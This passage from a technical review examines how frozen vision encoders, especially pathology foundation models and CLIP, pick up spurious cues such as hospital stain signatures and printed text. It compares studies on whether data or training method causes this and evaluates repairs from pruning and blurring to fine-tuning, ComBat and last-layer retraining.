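Grisi and colleagues ran this experiment with linear probes on all 20 encoders. They measured the loss of accuracy as a share of the probe's original advantage over guessing, and averaged it over the whole range of V. PathoROB's own measure gives the same result for a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 as for a fall from 0.95 to 0.79, because both are drops of about 17%. In a task with two classes, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, the new measure gives losses of 100% and 35%.

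Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of the other two collections. The Robustness Index predicted retained accuracy about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. This is the clearest evidence so far that the geometry of a representation affects the errors of classifiers built on it, because every encoder was tested with the same labels and patches, and the encoders' accuracy on tissue was only moderately related to their margins. The 20 encoders are not entirely independent, though. For example, H0-mini's developers trained it to imitate H-optimus-0, and several others come in families.

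The correlations were weaker when the test patches came from hospitals absent from the training data, at 0.64 on Camelyon, 0.85 on the four cancer types and 0.77 on the oesophageal tissue. This is to be expected, because a new hospital has its own signature, which may resemble that of one training hospital or of neither, and its slides may be harder to classify for other reasons.

The team also tested four encoders that summarise a whole slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. Averaged over the range of V, above-chance accuracy fell by 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. Only PRISM had a positive median margin, at 0.26, yet MOOZY lost slightly less accuracy. One exception among four encoders is weak evidence about the general pattern, but it does show that the classifier still needs to be tested when the margin is known.

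### Six encoders on whole slides

Pathologists diagnose patients from slides, and a slide contains thousands of patches. Errors on individual patches might cancel out, but all the patches on a slide carry the same hospital's signature, so there is no particular reason to expect the errors it causes to cancel.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six frozen encoders and four tasks, each with slides from two centres. The tasks were to distinguish benign from malignant skin tumours, lymph nodes with metastases from those without, two types of breast cancer, and two types of lung cancer. A small network combined the patch representations into one prediction per slide. They trained it at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with the number of training slides held constant, and always tested it on slides with no link between class and centre. For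 each setting, they drew ten random training sets in each of five folds.

To summarize the results, they plotted balanced accuracy against V and took the area under the curve (AUCC). If a classifier scored 90%, 88%, 84%, 76% and 52% at the five levels of V, the AUCC would be the average of the four midpoints (89, 86, 80 and 64), or about 80. The table gives the AUCC with ABMIL, the simpler of the two combining networks they tried.

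| Encoder | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| KAIKO | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 |

CONCH did best on average and KAIKO worst, with a gap of almost 18 points. The order at the two ends was the same with TransMIL, the other combining network, where they scored 81.4 and 65.3. Switching between the networks changed the average score by only about one point, so the choice of encoder mattered much more. A separate check of the representations, before any training on labels, also found the strongest grouping by centre in KAIKO, and the weakest in CONCH and KEEP. (Those two learned from images with text, and whether that explains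 their advantage is a question about causes.)

The AUCC combines a classifier's accuracy with its sensitivity to the hospital, which a developer would want to know separately. A classifier that scores 75% at every level has an AUCC of 75, and so does one that falls steadily from 100% to 50%, although only the second is affected by the hospital. KEEP's AUCC of 54.8 on lymph nodes is close to guessing, which suggests that the classifier hardly detected metastases even when the training data were balanced. We therefore can't infer much about the hospital's influence from that score.

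The ranking also depends on the task. The gap between the best and worst encoders was less than seven points on skin but 27 points on breast cancer. Virchow2 had the same median margin as CONCH on Camelyon patches but was almost 14 points behind it on lymph node slides. The two studies may have differed in magnification, patch size and slide selection.

### When the labels can't tell disease from hospital

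At V = 1, all the training slides of one class come from one hospital and all those of the other class come from the other. The labels therefore fit either feature equally well, as in the text-stamp example, where every sick patient had a stamp. A classifier that learned only the hospital would score 50% on the balanced test set.

A collapse at V = 1 is therefore expected and isn't, on its own, evidence of a fault in the encoder. The differences between encoders are more informative, since the classifiers were all trained on the same ambiguous labels. Carretero and colleagues report that most classifiers deteriorated substantially at high V, but those built on CONCH and KEEP held up well on breast cancer. In these two encoders, the disease apparently had enough weight in the representation for the classifier to use it even when the hospital would have predicted the label just as well.

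The breast cancer results come from few patients. The data contain only 39 slides of the rarer type, 18 from one centre and 21 from the other. With a fifth set aside for testing, a classifier at V = 1 can train on at most about 17 of these slides, and drawing new random samples doesn't add patients. A 27-point gap between encoders is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of three or four points could easily be. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that controlling V limits the number of training slides. They also tried ComBat, a statistical correction for differences between centres, but it didn't help consistently.

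### From artificial links to a clinic

These experiments show that a classifier can pick up which hospital an image came from in a frozen encoder's features and use that information, and that this is more likely with some encoders than others. They don't measure how many diagnoses would be wrong at a particular hospital.

One reason is that nobody has surveyed how strongly hospital and diagnosis are linked in the data behind clinical products. Combined slides from a screening programme and a cancer centre might well have a V of 0.6 or more. Data from twenty general hospitals would probably have a much weaker link and plenty of cases that contradict it. Most of the experiments above used only two to four centres at a time.

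The balanced test set is artificial too. In the earlier example with 100 slides and V = 0.6, a classifier that used only the hospital would score 50% on a balanced test. If the clinic's patients had the same mix as the training data, it would score 80%, which might seem a modest success. But it would miss all ten cancers at hospital B and wrongly flag all ten healthy people at hospital A. Neither score shows that the harm falls on patients who are unusual for their hospital.

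Cancer is more common among patients at a cancer centre, so the hospital is a legitimate clue, and a doctor would take it into account. But the doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in, and asks for a tissue analysis to get independent evidence. If the classifier bases its answer on the hospital, the doctor unknowingly counts the same fact twice.

Medical centres differ in their stains, scanners and surgical techniques, but also in their patients, who may be older or have more advanced disease at one centre than at another. De Jong and colleagues point out that these patient differences make it hard to remove a centre's signature without also removing something medically relevant. An experiment that changes only the stain or the scanner avoids this problem.

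*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) did this for seven AI models with soft-tissue tumours, which are rare and vary in appearance. The results were more encouraging: UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were robust to changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. TITAN was nevertheless one of the weaker slide encoders in the prostate experiment, with a median margin of −0.30. The two results are compatible because the soft-tissue study tested whether a classifier still works on slides with a new stain, while the prostate experiment tested what a classifier learns when the hospital predicts the diagnosis.

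## Does the fault lie in the data or in the learning method?

Kauffmann and colleagues write that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models are "due not so much to the data" as to the way the models learn, which keeps useful features out of the representation however many examples there are. Elsewhere they say only that the training algorithm plays an important role alongside uneven data. Controlled experiments support this weaker claim well, but the stronger one is doubtful because a training method seems to amplify a feature only when the training data make that feature useful.

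Their argument starts from the differences between encoders. CLIP responded to text and faces, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins to people's bodies, whereas the supervised network responded to the fish. Each encoder's preference suits its own training task. For anomaly detectors, they blame the model's structure, since D2Neighbors has nothing equivalent to the way supervised networks filter out fine noise.

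Comparing CLIP with SimCLR can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method, because the two models differ in both. CLIP learned from captioned pictures from the internet, and SimCLR learned from ImageNet without captions. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network make a better comparison, since all three are ResNet-50s that learned from ImageNet pictures. Their results suggest that the method matters. But the supervised network was also given a label for every fish, which could reasonably count as part of the data. People in the pictures may have affected its representation too, because pictures with people lay close together on each t-SNE map, apparently including the supervised network's.

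### What cropping and captions reward

SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching random crops of the same picture. A feature helps only if it appears in both crops, which favours whatever is in the middle. Suppose each crop is half as wide and half as high as the picture. Wherever it lies, it includes the exact centre. A point 5% in from the left edge and 5% up from the bottom falls inside only 1% of crops, and inside both crops of a pair about once in 10,000 pairs. (Real crops vary in size, so the actual contrast is less extreme.)

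This would explain why these two encoders ignored a logo in the corner, but not why they relied more on the angler than on the fish, because an angler usually holds the fish near the middle of the picture. The angler's larger size may be the reason, and experiments with digits support this possibility.

CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so text in a picture helps if the caption repeats it. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions do this in LAION-2B, a public collection of nearly two billion captioned pictures. They found text in 54.6% of the pictures, and in 61% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words.

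They then painted over the text and used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over randomly chosen areas instead lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the text. The creators of LAION-2B had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs that scored below 0.28, so the collection already reflected an earlier model's bias toward text.

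Kauffmann and colleagues count caption matching as a bias of the training method, but it rewards reading the text in a picture only because so many captions repeat that text. If people captioned garbage trucks without mentioning logos, a logo would be much less useful for finding the right caption.

### How one feature can suppress another

SimCLR and CLIP use contrastive training, which makes the right partner stand out among wrong ones. In SimCLR, if v is the representation of one crop, v⁺ that of its partner and vᵢ those of crops from other pictures, the loss is

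−log [ exp(v·v⁺/τ) / ( exp(v·v⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(v·vᵢ/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant called the temperature. Any feature that makes the partner stand out lowers the loss. Once one feature does this well enough, there is little left to gain from learning another. Researchers call the result feature suppression.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, showed that an easy feature can keep a network from learning about the photographs even when it carries little information. They added the same random number, as extra image channels, to both altered copies of each picture. With 10 bits there are 1,024 possible numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 pictures each one shares its number with about one other. With 15 bits, about 97% of the pictures have a unique number, and the encoder can match nearly all the copies without using the photographs. On CIFAR-10, adding fewer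 than 15 bits made the representations as poor as if the network had ignored the photographs.

Changing the batch size or the type of contrastive loss didn't prevent this. A variational autoencoder, which learns by rebuilding pictures, was affected far less in the same test on handwritten digits, as expected, since it can't rebuild a digit from a random number. Neither method uses labels, so labels can't explain the difference. BYOL, which has no wrong partners to compare, was also affected in a preliminary test, so the problem isn't limited to losses of the form above.

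*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives a partly mathematical explanation. If pictures vary in colour and shape, with the two unrelated and each spread evenly around a circle, an encoder that outputs only colour puts both copies of a picture at the same point and spreads different pictures evenly. So does an encoder that outputs only shape. Robinson and colleagues proved that, in an idealised case of this kind with unlimited wrong partners, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses a given feature or separates all its values.

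*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) makes the same argument and attributes the fault to the uniformity loss, the part of the loss that spreads the representations out. But the proof shows only that the loss is the same whether the representation encodes colour or shape. Which one it encodes must therefore depend on something else, such as the structure of the network, which feature the network learns first, or how the features vary in the data.

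The proof also defines a suppressed feature as one that has no effect on the distribution of representations, but real encoders rarely suppress a feature so completely. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) instead defines suppression relative to a chosen family of target features, and counts it as present if the representation misses at least one of them. This is closer to the fish experiment, where the fish features were weak but probably not absent, but it again requires someone to decide which features matter.

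### Same pictures, different training

In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li placed two handwritten digits on each picture. One was always 20 pixels wide and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained one network with labels and others with SimCLR, using the same random cropping, and tested how well a linear classifier could recognise the small digit. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

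| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 50 pixels | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 pixels | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 pixels | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

The failure needed both SimCLR and a dominant object in the data. In the last row, the data are the same for every network, and the training method makes a difference of up to 79 points. Chen, Luo and Li's results strongly support the view that contrastive training can lose a feature that other training keeps. Down each SimCLR column, only the pictures change, and the difference is almost as large. When both digits were 20 pixels wide, SimCLR did nearly as well as training with labels.

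SimCLR's accuracy on the larger digit never fell below 97.7%. This fits the suggestion that representations capture anglers at the expense of fish because anglers take up more of the picture. The comparison with training on labels is somewhat unfair, though, since the labels presumably covered both digits and so forced the network to learn the small one. The pictures are also artificial, as Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge.

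Robinson and colleagues changed the method less drastically. They used SimCLR with different settings to train 33 encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower training loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. A developer who chose the encoder with the lowest loss would often have got the one that relied most on colour.

One of the settings they changed was the temperature, τ. In training, the push away from a wrong partner is proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its similarity to the picture. If two wrong partners have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first gets about 3 times as much weight as the second at τ = 0.5 and about 160,000 times as much at τ = 0.05. For an encoder that relies on colour, the most similar wrong partners have the same colour as the picture. A low temperature concentrates training on these partners,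 which the encoder can tell apart from the picture only by shape or texture. As expected, a low temperature improved the encoder's representation of shape and texture, but it worsened that of colour.

Robinson and colleagues also changed the loss so that an encoder could no longer minimize it using only the features it already relied on. The encoder then represented all three features better on the same pictures, which is further evidence that the method matters. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the change raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.1%. Suppression may be less severe in ordinary photographs than in pictures designed to produce it, although average accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes.

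The size of the representation and the way the training pictures are altered also matter. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that easy irrelevant features can suppress the class feature when the representation has too few dimensions, and reports that adding dimensions reduced the problem in the random-number test. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) cites work showing that some alterations destroy the information an encoder would need to learn a feature.

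In supervised learning, too, changing either the data or the method changes the bias. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained supervised networks on coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased their reliance on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the labels. Training on smaller batches reduced that reliance.

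### Same training, different data

The most direct evidence against blaming the method comes from sound recordings. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, added a large amount of speech to the training data of an encoder that matches sounds with text. Accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

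He then used the same procedure to train the same encoder further on two other collections. One had 7,442 clips of actors who spoke twelve fixed sentences in different emotional tones. The other had 29,428 clips with varied captions that all mentioned an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. After the same number of passes through the data, the small collection raised emotion accuracy to 50.8%, while the large one left it at 21.0%.

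According to Tonmoy, a model trained contrastively encodes a feature only if that feature is needed to tell the right match from the wrong ones. If a caption describes a man yelling near some ducks, the ducks are enough to identify the clip, so the model doesn't need to encode the yelling. When several actors say the same sentence, the words no longer identify the clip, so tone of voice becomes useful.

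Actors also recorded the speech in the main emotion test, so part of the gain could come from the similarity between the two collections. Tonmoy has a better test of the explanation. He kept the recordings in the large collection but replaced their varied captions with a small set that distinguished clips by emotion. Emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points, averaged over three training runs. Grouping clips with similar captions into the same batch didn't have this effect.

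This result comes from one encoder in one preprint, and most of the encoder's weights stayed frozen. Accuracy also depended on matching a clip with the name of an emotion, so a linear probe might have found emotional information that the test missed. Still, the result supports the claim by Kauffmann and colleagues that more data may not help, since using four times as many clips brought no improvement. But the composition of the data determined what the encoder learned while the training method stayed the same.

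Similarly, Lin and colleagues used the same method to train several CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B, selected by how much text the pictures contained and how much of it the captions repeated. Models trained on captions that repeated the text became good at spotting words but lost most of their general ability to match pictures with descriptions. Caption matching therefore doesn't inevitably produce an encoder as dependent on text as these models were.

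### Do pathology encoders settle it?

Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, an encoder for ordinary photographs, as a control in their test of 20 pathology encoders. Its median margin on the Camelyon patches was 0.05, so tissue type slightly outweighed the hospital. Eleven of the pathology encoders, including UNI, Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L, had lower medians.

One explanation is that these encoders learned the hospital's signature from the slides. A slide's stain is visible in every crop, so an encoder can use it to match crops from the same slide, much as it could use a random number shared by two copies. Another is that DINOv2-B is just less sensitive to fine differences of any kind between slides. Predictions from its nearest neighbours were the least accurate of any encoder's for both the hospital (91%) and the tissue type (92%).

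The general training method can't easily explain the differences among the pathology encoders. UNI, Virchow2 and Hibou-L were all trained with versions of the DINOv2 method, yet their medians (−0.03, 0.20 and −0.44) span the whole range of the 20 encoders. The three were trained on different slides, but also with different settings and network sizes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

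Midnight-12k's results also hint that the data matter. Its developers trained it only on slides from the public collection TCGA. It ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the four cancer types, whose patches come from TCGA. Grisi and colleagues suggest that this overlap may account for part of the result. But Midnight-12k also ranked first on the oesophageal tissue, so the overlap may not be the whole explanation.

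Carretero and colleagues suggest that the hospital had the least influence on CONCH and KEEP because these models were trained with text. But Kauffmann and colleagues blame training with text for CLIP's reliance on logos.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of training depends on what the captions describe. A description of a tissue sample usually mentions the tissue and the disease, and rarely the scanner or the shade of the stain, so these traces of the hospital do little to help an encoder match slides with descriptions. Web captions often repeat words printed in the image, so detecting those words helps CLIP match images with captions. The same kind of training could then suppress an irrelevant cue in one field and amplify one in another.

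This reading is only plausible, because the six encoders also differed in their slides, network designs and sizes. MUSK, another pathology encoder that learned from text, had a median margin of only 0.04 in the test by Grisi and colleagues, compared with 0.20 for CONCH. Training with text is evidently not enough to remove the hospital's influence.

### The comparison that would decide it

To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning method, researchers would have to train several methods on one dataset and one method on several datasets, keeping the network, the number of pictures and the length of training the same. To study text in pictures, they could copy a set of captioned photographs and remove from the copy's captions any words printed in the photographs. On each version, they would train one encoder by caption matching and another by crop matching. They would then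 use BiLRP to measure how much the printed text contributes to the similarity between pictures, and test the classifiers built on each encoder by adding logos to the pictures.

If the method is mainly at fault, the encoder trained by caption matching should depend heavily on text with either set of captions. If the data are mainly at fault, that dependence should disappear with the rewritten captions, and an encoder trained by crop matching should depend somewhat on text whenever the pictures contain enough of it. The evidence so far suggests that heavy dependence appears only when an encoder is trained by caption matching on captions that repeat the text. Changing either the method or the captions would then remove most of the fault, so it would make little sense to call one of them the primary cause.

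A similar experiment could test the cropping explanation. Researchers could paste the same person into the middle of some training pictures and near the edge of others, at several sizes, and train SimCLR on each set. If the explanation is right, people near the edge should have much less influence on the representation, provided they are small enough for most crops to miss them.

The sticky-note tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, described earlier, include both comparisons on a small scale. With the training data fixed, the average accuracies of SigLIP and CLIP encoders differed by only about 7 points. With the CLIP design fixed, the best and worst of ten encoders trained on different datasets were more than 23 points apart. The range among ten encoders tends to be wider than the gap between two averages. SigLIP and CLIP are also both forms of caption matching, so a more different method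 might have made a larger difference. But at least for misleading text, the choice of data can matter a great deal even when the method stays the same.

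## Should the repair be made in the representation or in the classifier?

Retraining an encoder with better data or a different method is expensive, and most developers use encoders that other people have published. They can still alter such an encoder, which could benefit every classifier built on it, or correct one classifier at a time.

Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the encoder, because correcting a classifier helps with only one task and developers have to start again for the next. They add that a flaw can stay in an encoder long after people discover it, since new versions come out slowly and retraining is expensive. But this delay is also a reason to repair classifiers, because a hospital that learns of a flaw today can't wait for the next release.

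The main argument for repairing the classifier is that which features are wrong depends only on the task. Bender and colleagues worked on a toxicology test that classifies ovarian follicles in rats as "primordial" or "growing". The two classes differ in the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A classifier can therefore do well using size alone, although size indicates the wrong class for 272 of the 1,507 follicles in the collection. Size is spurious for this task, but a general pathology encoder that ignored it could not be used to measure tumours.

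The case for repairing the encoder is strongest when the cue is irrelevant to almost everything people use the encoder for. Hardly any diagnosis depends on the brand of the scanner, for example, so removing scanner traces from an encoder should do little harm.

### Removing the parts of CLIP that respond to text

A feature map is the grid of outputs from one filter in a network, and it shows where in the picture that filter responds. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps that responded most to text from an early layer of CLIP, then tested truck classification again with and without an added logo. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column converts the difference into pictures out of 400.

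| Feature maps removed | Original pictures | With added logo | Pictures lost to the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 0 |

Removing one map undid most of the damage, and removing five or ten undid nearly all of it without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. With 20 maps removed, the logo still had no effect, but the classifier got 15 fewer of the original pictures right. The extra maps evidently contained something useful for recognising trucks.

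The researchers chose the maps for their response to text and then tested the result on pictures with a text logo. This shows that they could remove the weakness they had found, but not that the pruned encoder is better for other tasks, which is the main reason for repairing an encoder. They report no results for the pruned encoder on fish, where CLIP's wrong cue was faces, or on any task that requires reading.

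They also didn't prune PubMedCLIP, although they blamed its response to text for the false positives on chest X-rays. If text was responsible, a pruned version should wrongly flag fewer than ten of the 25 COVID-negative GitHub scans. If it still flagged ten, other differences between the sources would be the more likely explanation.

### Blurring images before anomaly detection

For the anomaly detectors that relied on pixel noise, Kauffmann and colleagues blurred every training and test image with an 11 × 11 Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The table gives the average F1 before and after the change in image resizing.

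| Detector | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors (ℓ2) | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors (ℓ1) | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors (ℓ4) | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

All four detectors now beat the 0.88 that comes from flagging every item as defective, but the improvement is uneven. With the blur and the new resizing, the ℓ2 version of D2Neighbors scored 0.98 on toothbrushes, where flagging everything scores 0.83. On pills it scored 0.92, the same as flagging everything.

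A simplified calculation suggests why blurring can help with thin defects as well as broad ones. Suppose the filter is a plain average over 11 × 11 pixels and the detector adds up squared differences.

- Random speckle keeps only 1/121 of its contribution to the score.
- A straight scratch one pixel wide spreads over 11 pixels at 1/11 of its strength, so it keeps 11 × (1/11)² = 1/11.
- A stain much larger than the filter keeps nearly everything.
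- A defect of a single pixel keeps 1/121, the same as the speckle.

The scratch therefore stands out from the noise 11 times as much as before, which may be why blurring helped with bent bristles. But the single-pixel defect stands out no more than it did. A factory that looks for pinholes could blur them away along with the noise.

The resizing test was also an easy one for this repair. Antialiasing and blurring both average neighbouring pixels, so once the detector blurs everything, the old and new resizing methods give it nearly the same image. The result is little evidence of how the detector would handle a darker room or a moved camera. Kauffmann and colleagues tested only the five product categories on which D2Neighbors already did well, so the effect of blurring on the other ten is also unclear.

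### Fine-tuning pathology encoders

Two studies from 2026 fine-tuned pathology encoders to ignore stains and scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a method called SPECTRA, which uses the public PLISM collection. To build PLISM, researchers stained samples of 46 human tissue types in 13 ways and scanned them on seven scanners, so each spot of tissue appears in 91 versions.

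At each training step, SPECTRA takes patches from the same 900 spots in two of these versions. For each patch in one version, the encoder has to find the patch from the same spot among the 900 in the other. This is contrastive training, the same general method that can make an encoder rely on an easy cue. Here, however, all 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the encoder can identify the right one only by its tissue.

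The training adjusts a small set of add-on weights, less than 5% of the encoder's own, and the best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 steps. The effort of retraining is therefore a weaker objection than it might seem, at least for a cue that people can vary in the laboratory.

The other study, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, doesn't explain its training procedure, but its results are similar. The table gives the average Robustness Index for the five encoders that both studies fine-tuned. (Above 0.5, tissue outweighs the hospital among the neighbours that the index counts.)

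| Encoder | Before | After, *Robustifying* | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Phikon-v2 changed the most. Before the fine-tuning in *Robustifying*, its clusters of Camelyon patches partly matched the hospitals and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they matched cancer status fairly well and barely matched the hospitals. The fine-tuning used no images from the five Camelyon hospitals, so the encoder had not simply learned to ignore those particular hospitals.

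The SPECTRA results are somewhat too favourable, because its developers also used the index to choose which version of each encoder to keep. This probably doesn't explain a rise from 0.47 to 0.84, but it could affect small differences.

### What did the fine-tuning cost?

*Robustifying* reports no trade-off between robustness and performance, and an average improvement of 43% across three sets of benchmarks. The percentage is misleading because, according to the paper's table, it refers to the fall in each encoder's total rank (lower is better) among 20 models, half of which were the fine-tuned versions. The underlying scores changed much less. On 63 whole-slide tasks, for example, the average rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The average accuracy of linear probes on small tissue patches fell for four of the ten encoders, by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

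Some losses in SPECTRA's detailed results are larger than its averages suggest. On TCGA-uniform, a collection of 32 cancer types, scores fell in 20 of the 21 combinations of seven encoders and three kinds of classifier, by 5.0 points on average. For four of the seven encoders, the classifiers' confidence also matched their accuracy less closely.

A lower score on TCGA isn't necessarily bad. Each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so an encoder that recognises the site can help a classifier guess the cancer. The fine-tuned encoders may have lost this shortcut, or they may have lost real information about tissue, and SPECTRA's developers acknowledge that they can't tell which. Testing the encoders before and after fine-tuning on the same cancer types from hospitals outside TCGA would help tell these apart. If the original encoders are no better there, their advantage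 on TCGA probably came from recognising the site.

SPECTRA is also the best test so far of whether one repair can serve many tasks. With the repair, the average AUC across 38 slide-level tasks from another collection, CPTAC, rose for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038. But results got worse on some tasks. For grading squamous cell lung cancer (judging how abnormal the tumour looks), the AUC fell for every encoder, by 0.016 to 0.085. For grading head and neck cancer, it fell for five of the seven.

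These are small clinical collections, and grading standards may differ between hospitals, so some of this loss could also come from losing a shortcut. It is still a warning against replacing an encoder in a grading system because the new one has a better average. The training could plausibly remove useful detail, since the differently stained images in PLISM come from neighbouring slices of tissue, and SPECTRA therefore partly trains the encoder to ignore small but real differences between slices.

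Neither study reports what happens when a classifier's training data link hospital to diagnosis, the situation where the fine-tuning should help. Among the encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested, those with a higher index tended to lose less accuracy. But that relationship may be weaker for encoders whose developers used the index to choose between versions.

### Subtracting the hospital with ComBat

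ComBat, a statistical method from genetics, corrects the representations without changing the encoder. It estimates how much each hospital shifts and rescales their values, then reverses both effects. This might seem promising, because *Robustifying* found that a change of scanner moved one encoder's representations in roughly the same direction for every patch.

Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat to all 48 combinations of encoder, task and combining network in their whole-slide experiment. Their summary score, which averages accuracy over weak and strong links between hospital and diagnosis, fell in 34 combinations and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. ComBat raised the score in nine of the 12 lymph-node combinations but lowered it in 11 of the 12 breast-cancer combinations.

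Correcting a representation for differences between hospitals can also remove information about disease. Suppose every training slide from hospital A shows cancer, every slide from hospital B shows healthy tissue, and a feature is 1 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue. The feature's average is 1 at A and 0 at B, so subtracting each hospital's average leaves 0 for every slide. The batch-correction method ComBat can try to protect differences that belong to the diagnosis, but when hospital and diagnosis coincide completely, the data don't show which differences those are.

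This may explain the breast cancer results. CONCH and KEEP had still scored well on that task when hospital and diagnosis were strongly linked, so their scores had the most room to fall. They fell by 4.0 to 8.5 points with ComBat, while no other encoder lost more than about two. Carretero and colleagues don't report ComBat's effect separately for each strength of the link, so we can't tell whether most of the loss occurs when the link is strong.

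### Retraining only the last layer

The simplest repair in the classifier is to train it on balanced data. "Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed this for networks trained with labels. Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), freezes every layer except the last and refits that one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. A group is a combination of class and cue, such as "healthy with a stamp". Someone who already trains a linear probe on a frozen encoder only has to choose the labelled examples differently.

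DFR needs a group label for each example in the balanced set, and the smallest group limits the size of that set. In the follicle collection, the smallest group is the 117 small growing follicles, so a balanced set could contain at most 468 of the 1,507 images.

Bender and colleagues (2025) compared DFR with other repairs on five tasks. The cues in three of them were the brightness of the background behind a square, a copyright tag on pictures of smiling people, and the sex of people with blond hair. The other two were Camelyon, where the cue was the hospital, and the follicle task. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups in each task. A classifier that used only the cue would get two groups right and two wrong, and score 50.

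| Repair | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Camelyon | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Projection (P-ClArC) | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Penalty on sensitivity to the cue (RR-ClArC) | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterexamples (CFKD) | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

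Retraining the last layer helped a lot on Camelyon but hardly at all on the squares and the copyright tag. Perhaps the networks for those two tasks had barely learned the core feature, in which case no choice of last-layer weights could recover it. The labelled sets were also small, with 1,000 images for every task except the follicles, and the cue matched the label in nearly every image.

### Projecting the cue out

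P-ClArC removes the cue from the representation, but does so for a single task and with that task's labels. It first compares examples of one class with and without the cue to find the direction v (of length one) in which the cue moves the representation. It then replaces each representation a with

a − v(v·a) + v(v·z),

where z is the average of the examples without the cue. Every example now has the same value along v, so the classifier can't use that direction.

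In the earlier text-stamp example, the stamp had its own number, so v = (1, 0) and the projection turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), leaving the disease's number unchanged. But if the encoder mixed the two features so that v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection would shrink the difference between sick and healthy patients from 1 to 0.6. Delzer and Bender warn that such overlap is likely in small datasets, and that a wrong cue for one class can be valid evidence for another, as printed words are for a police van.

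### Generating counterexamples

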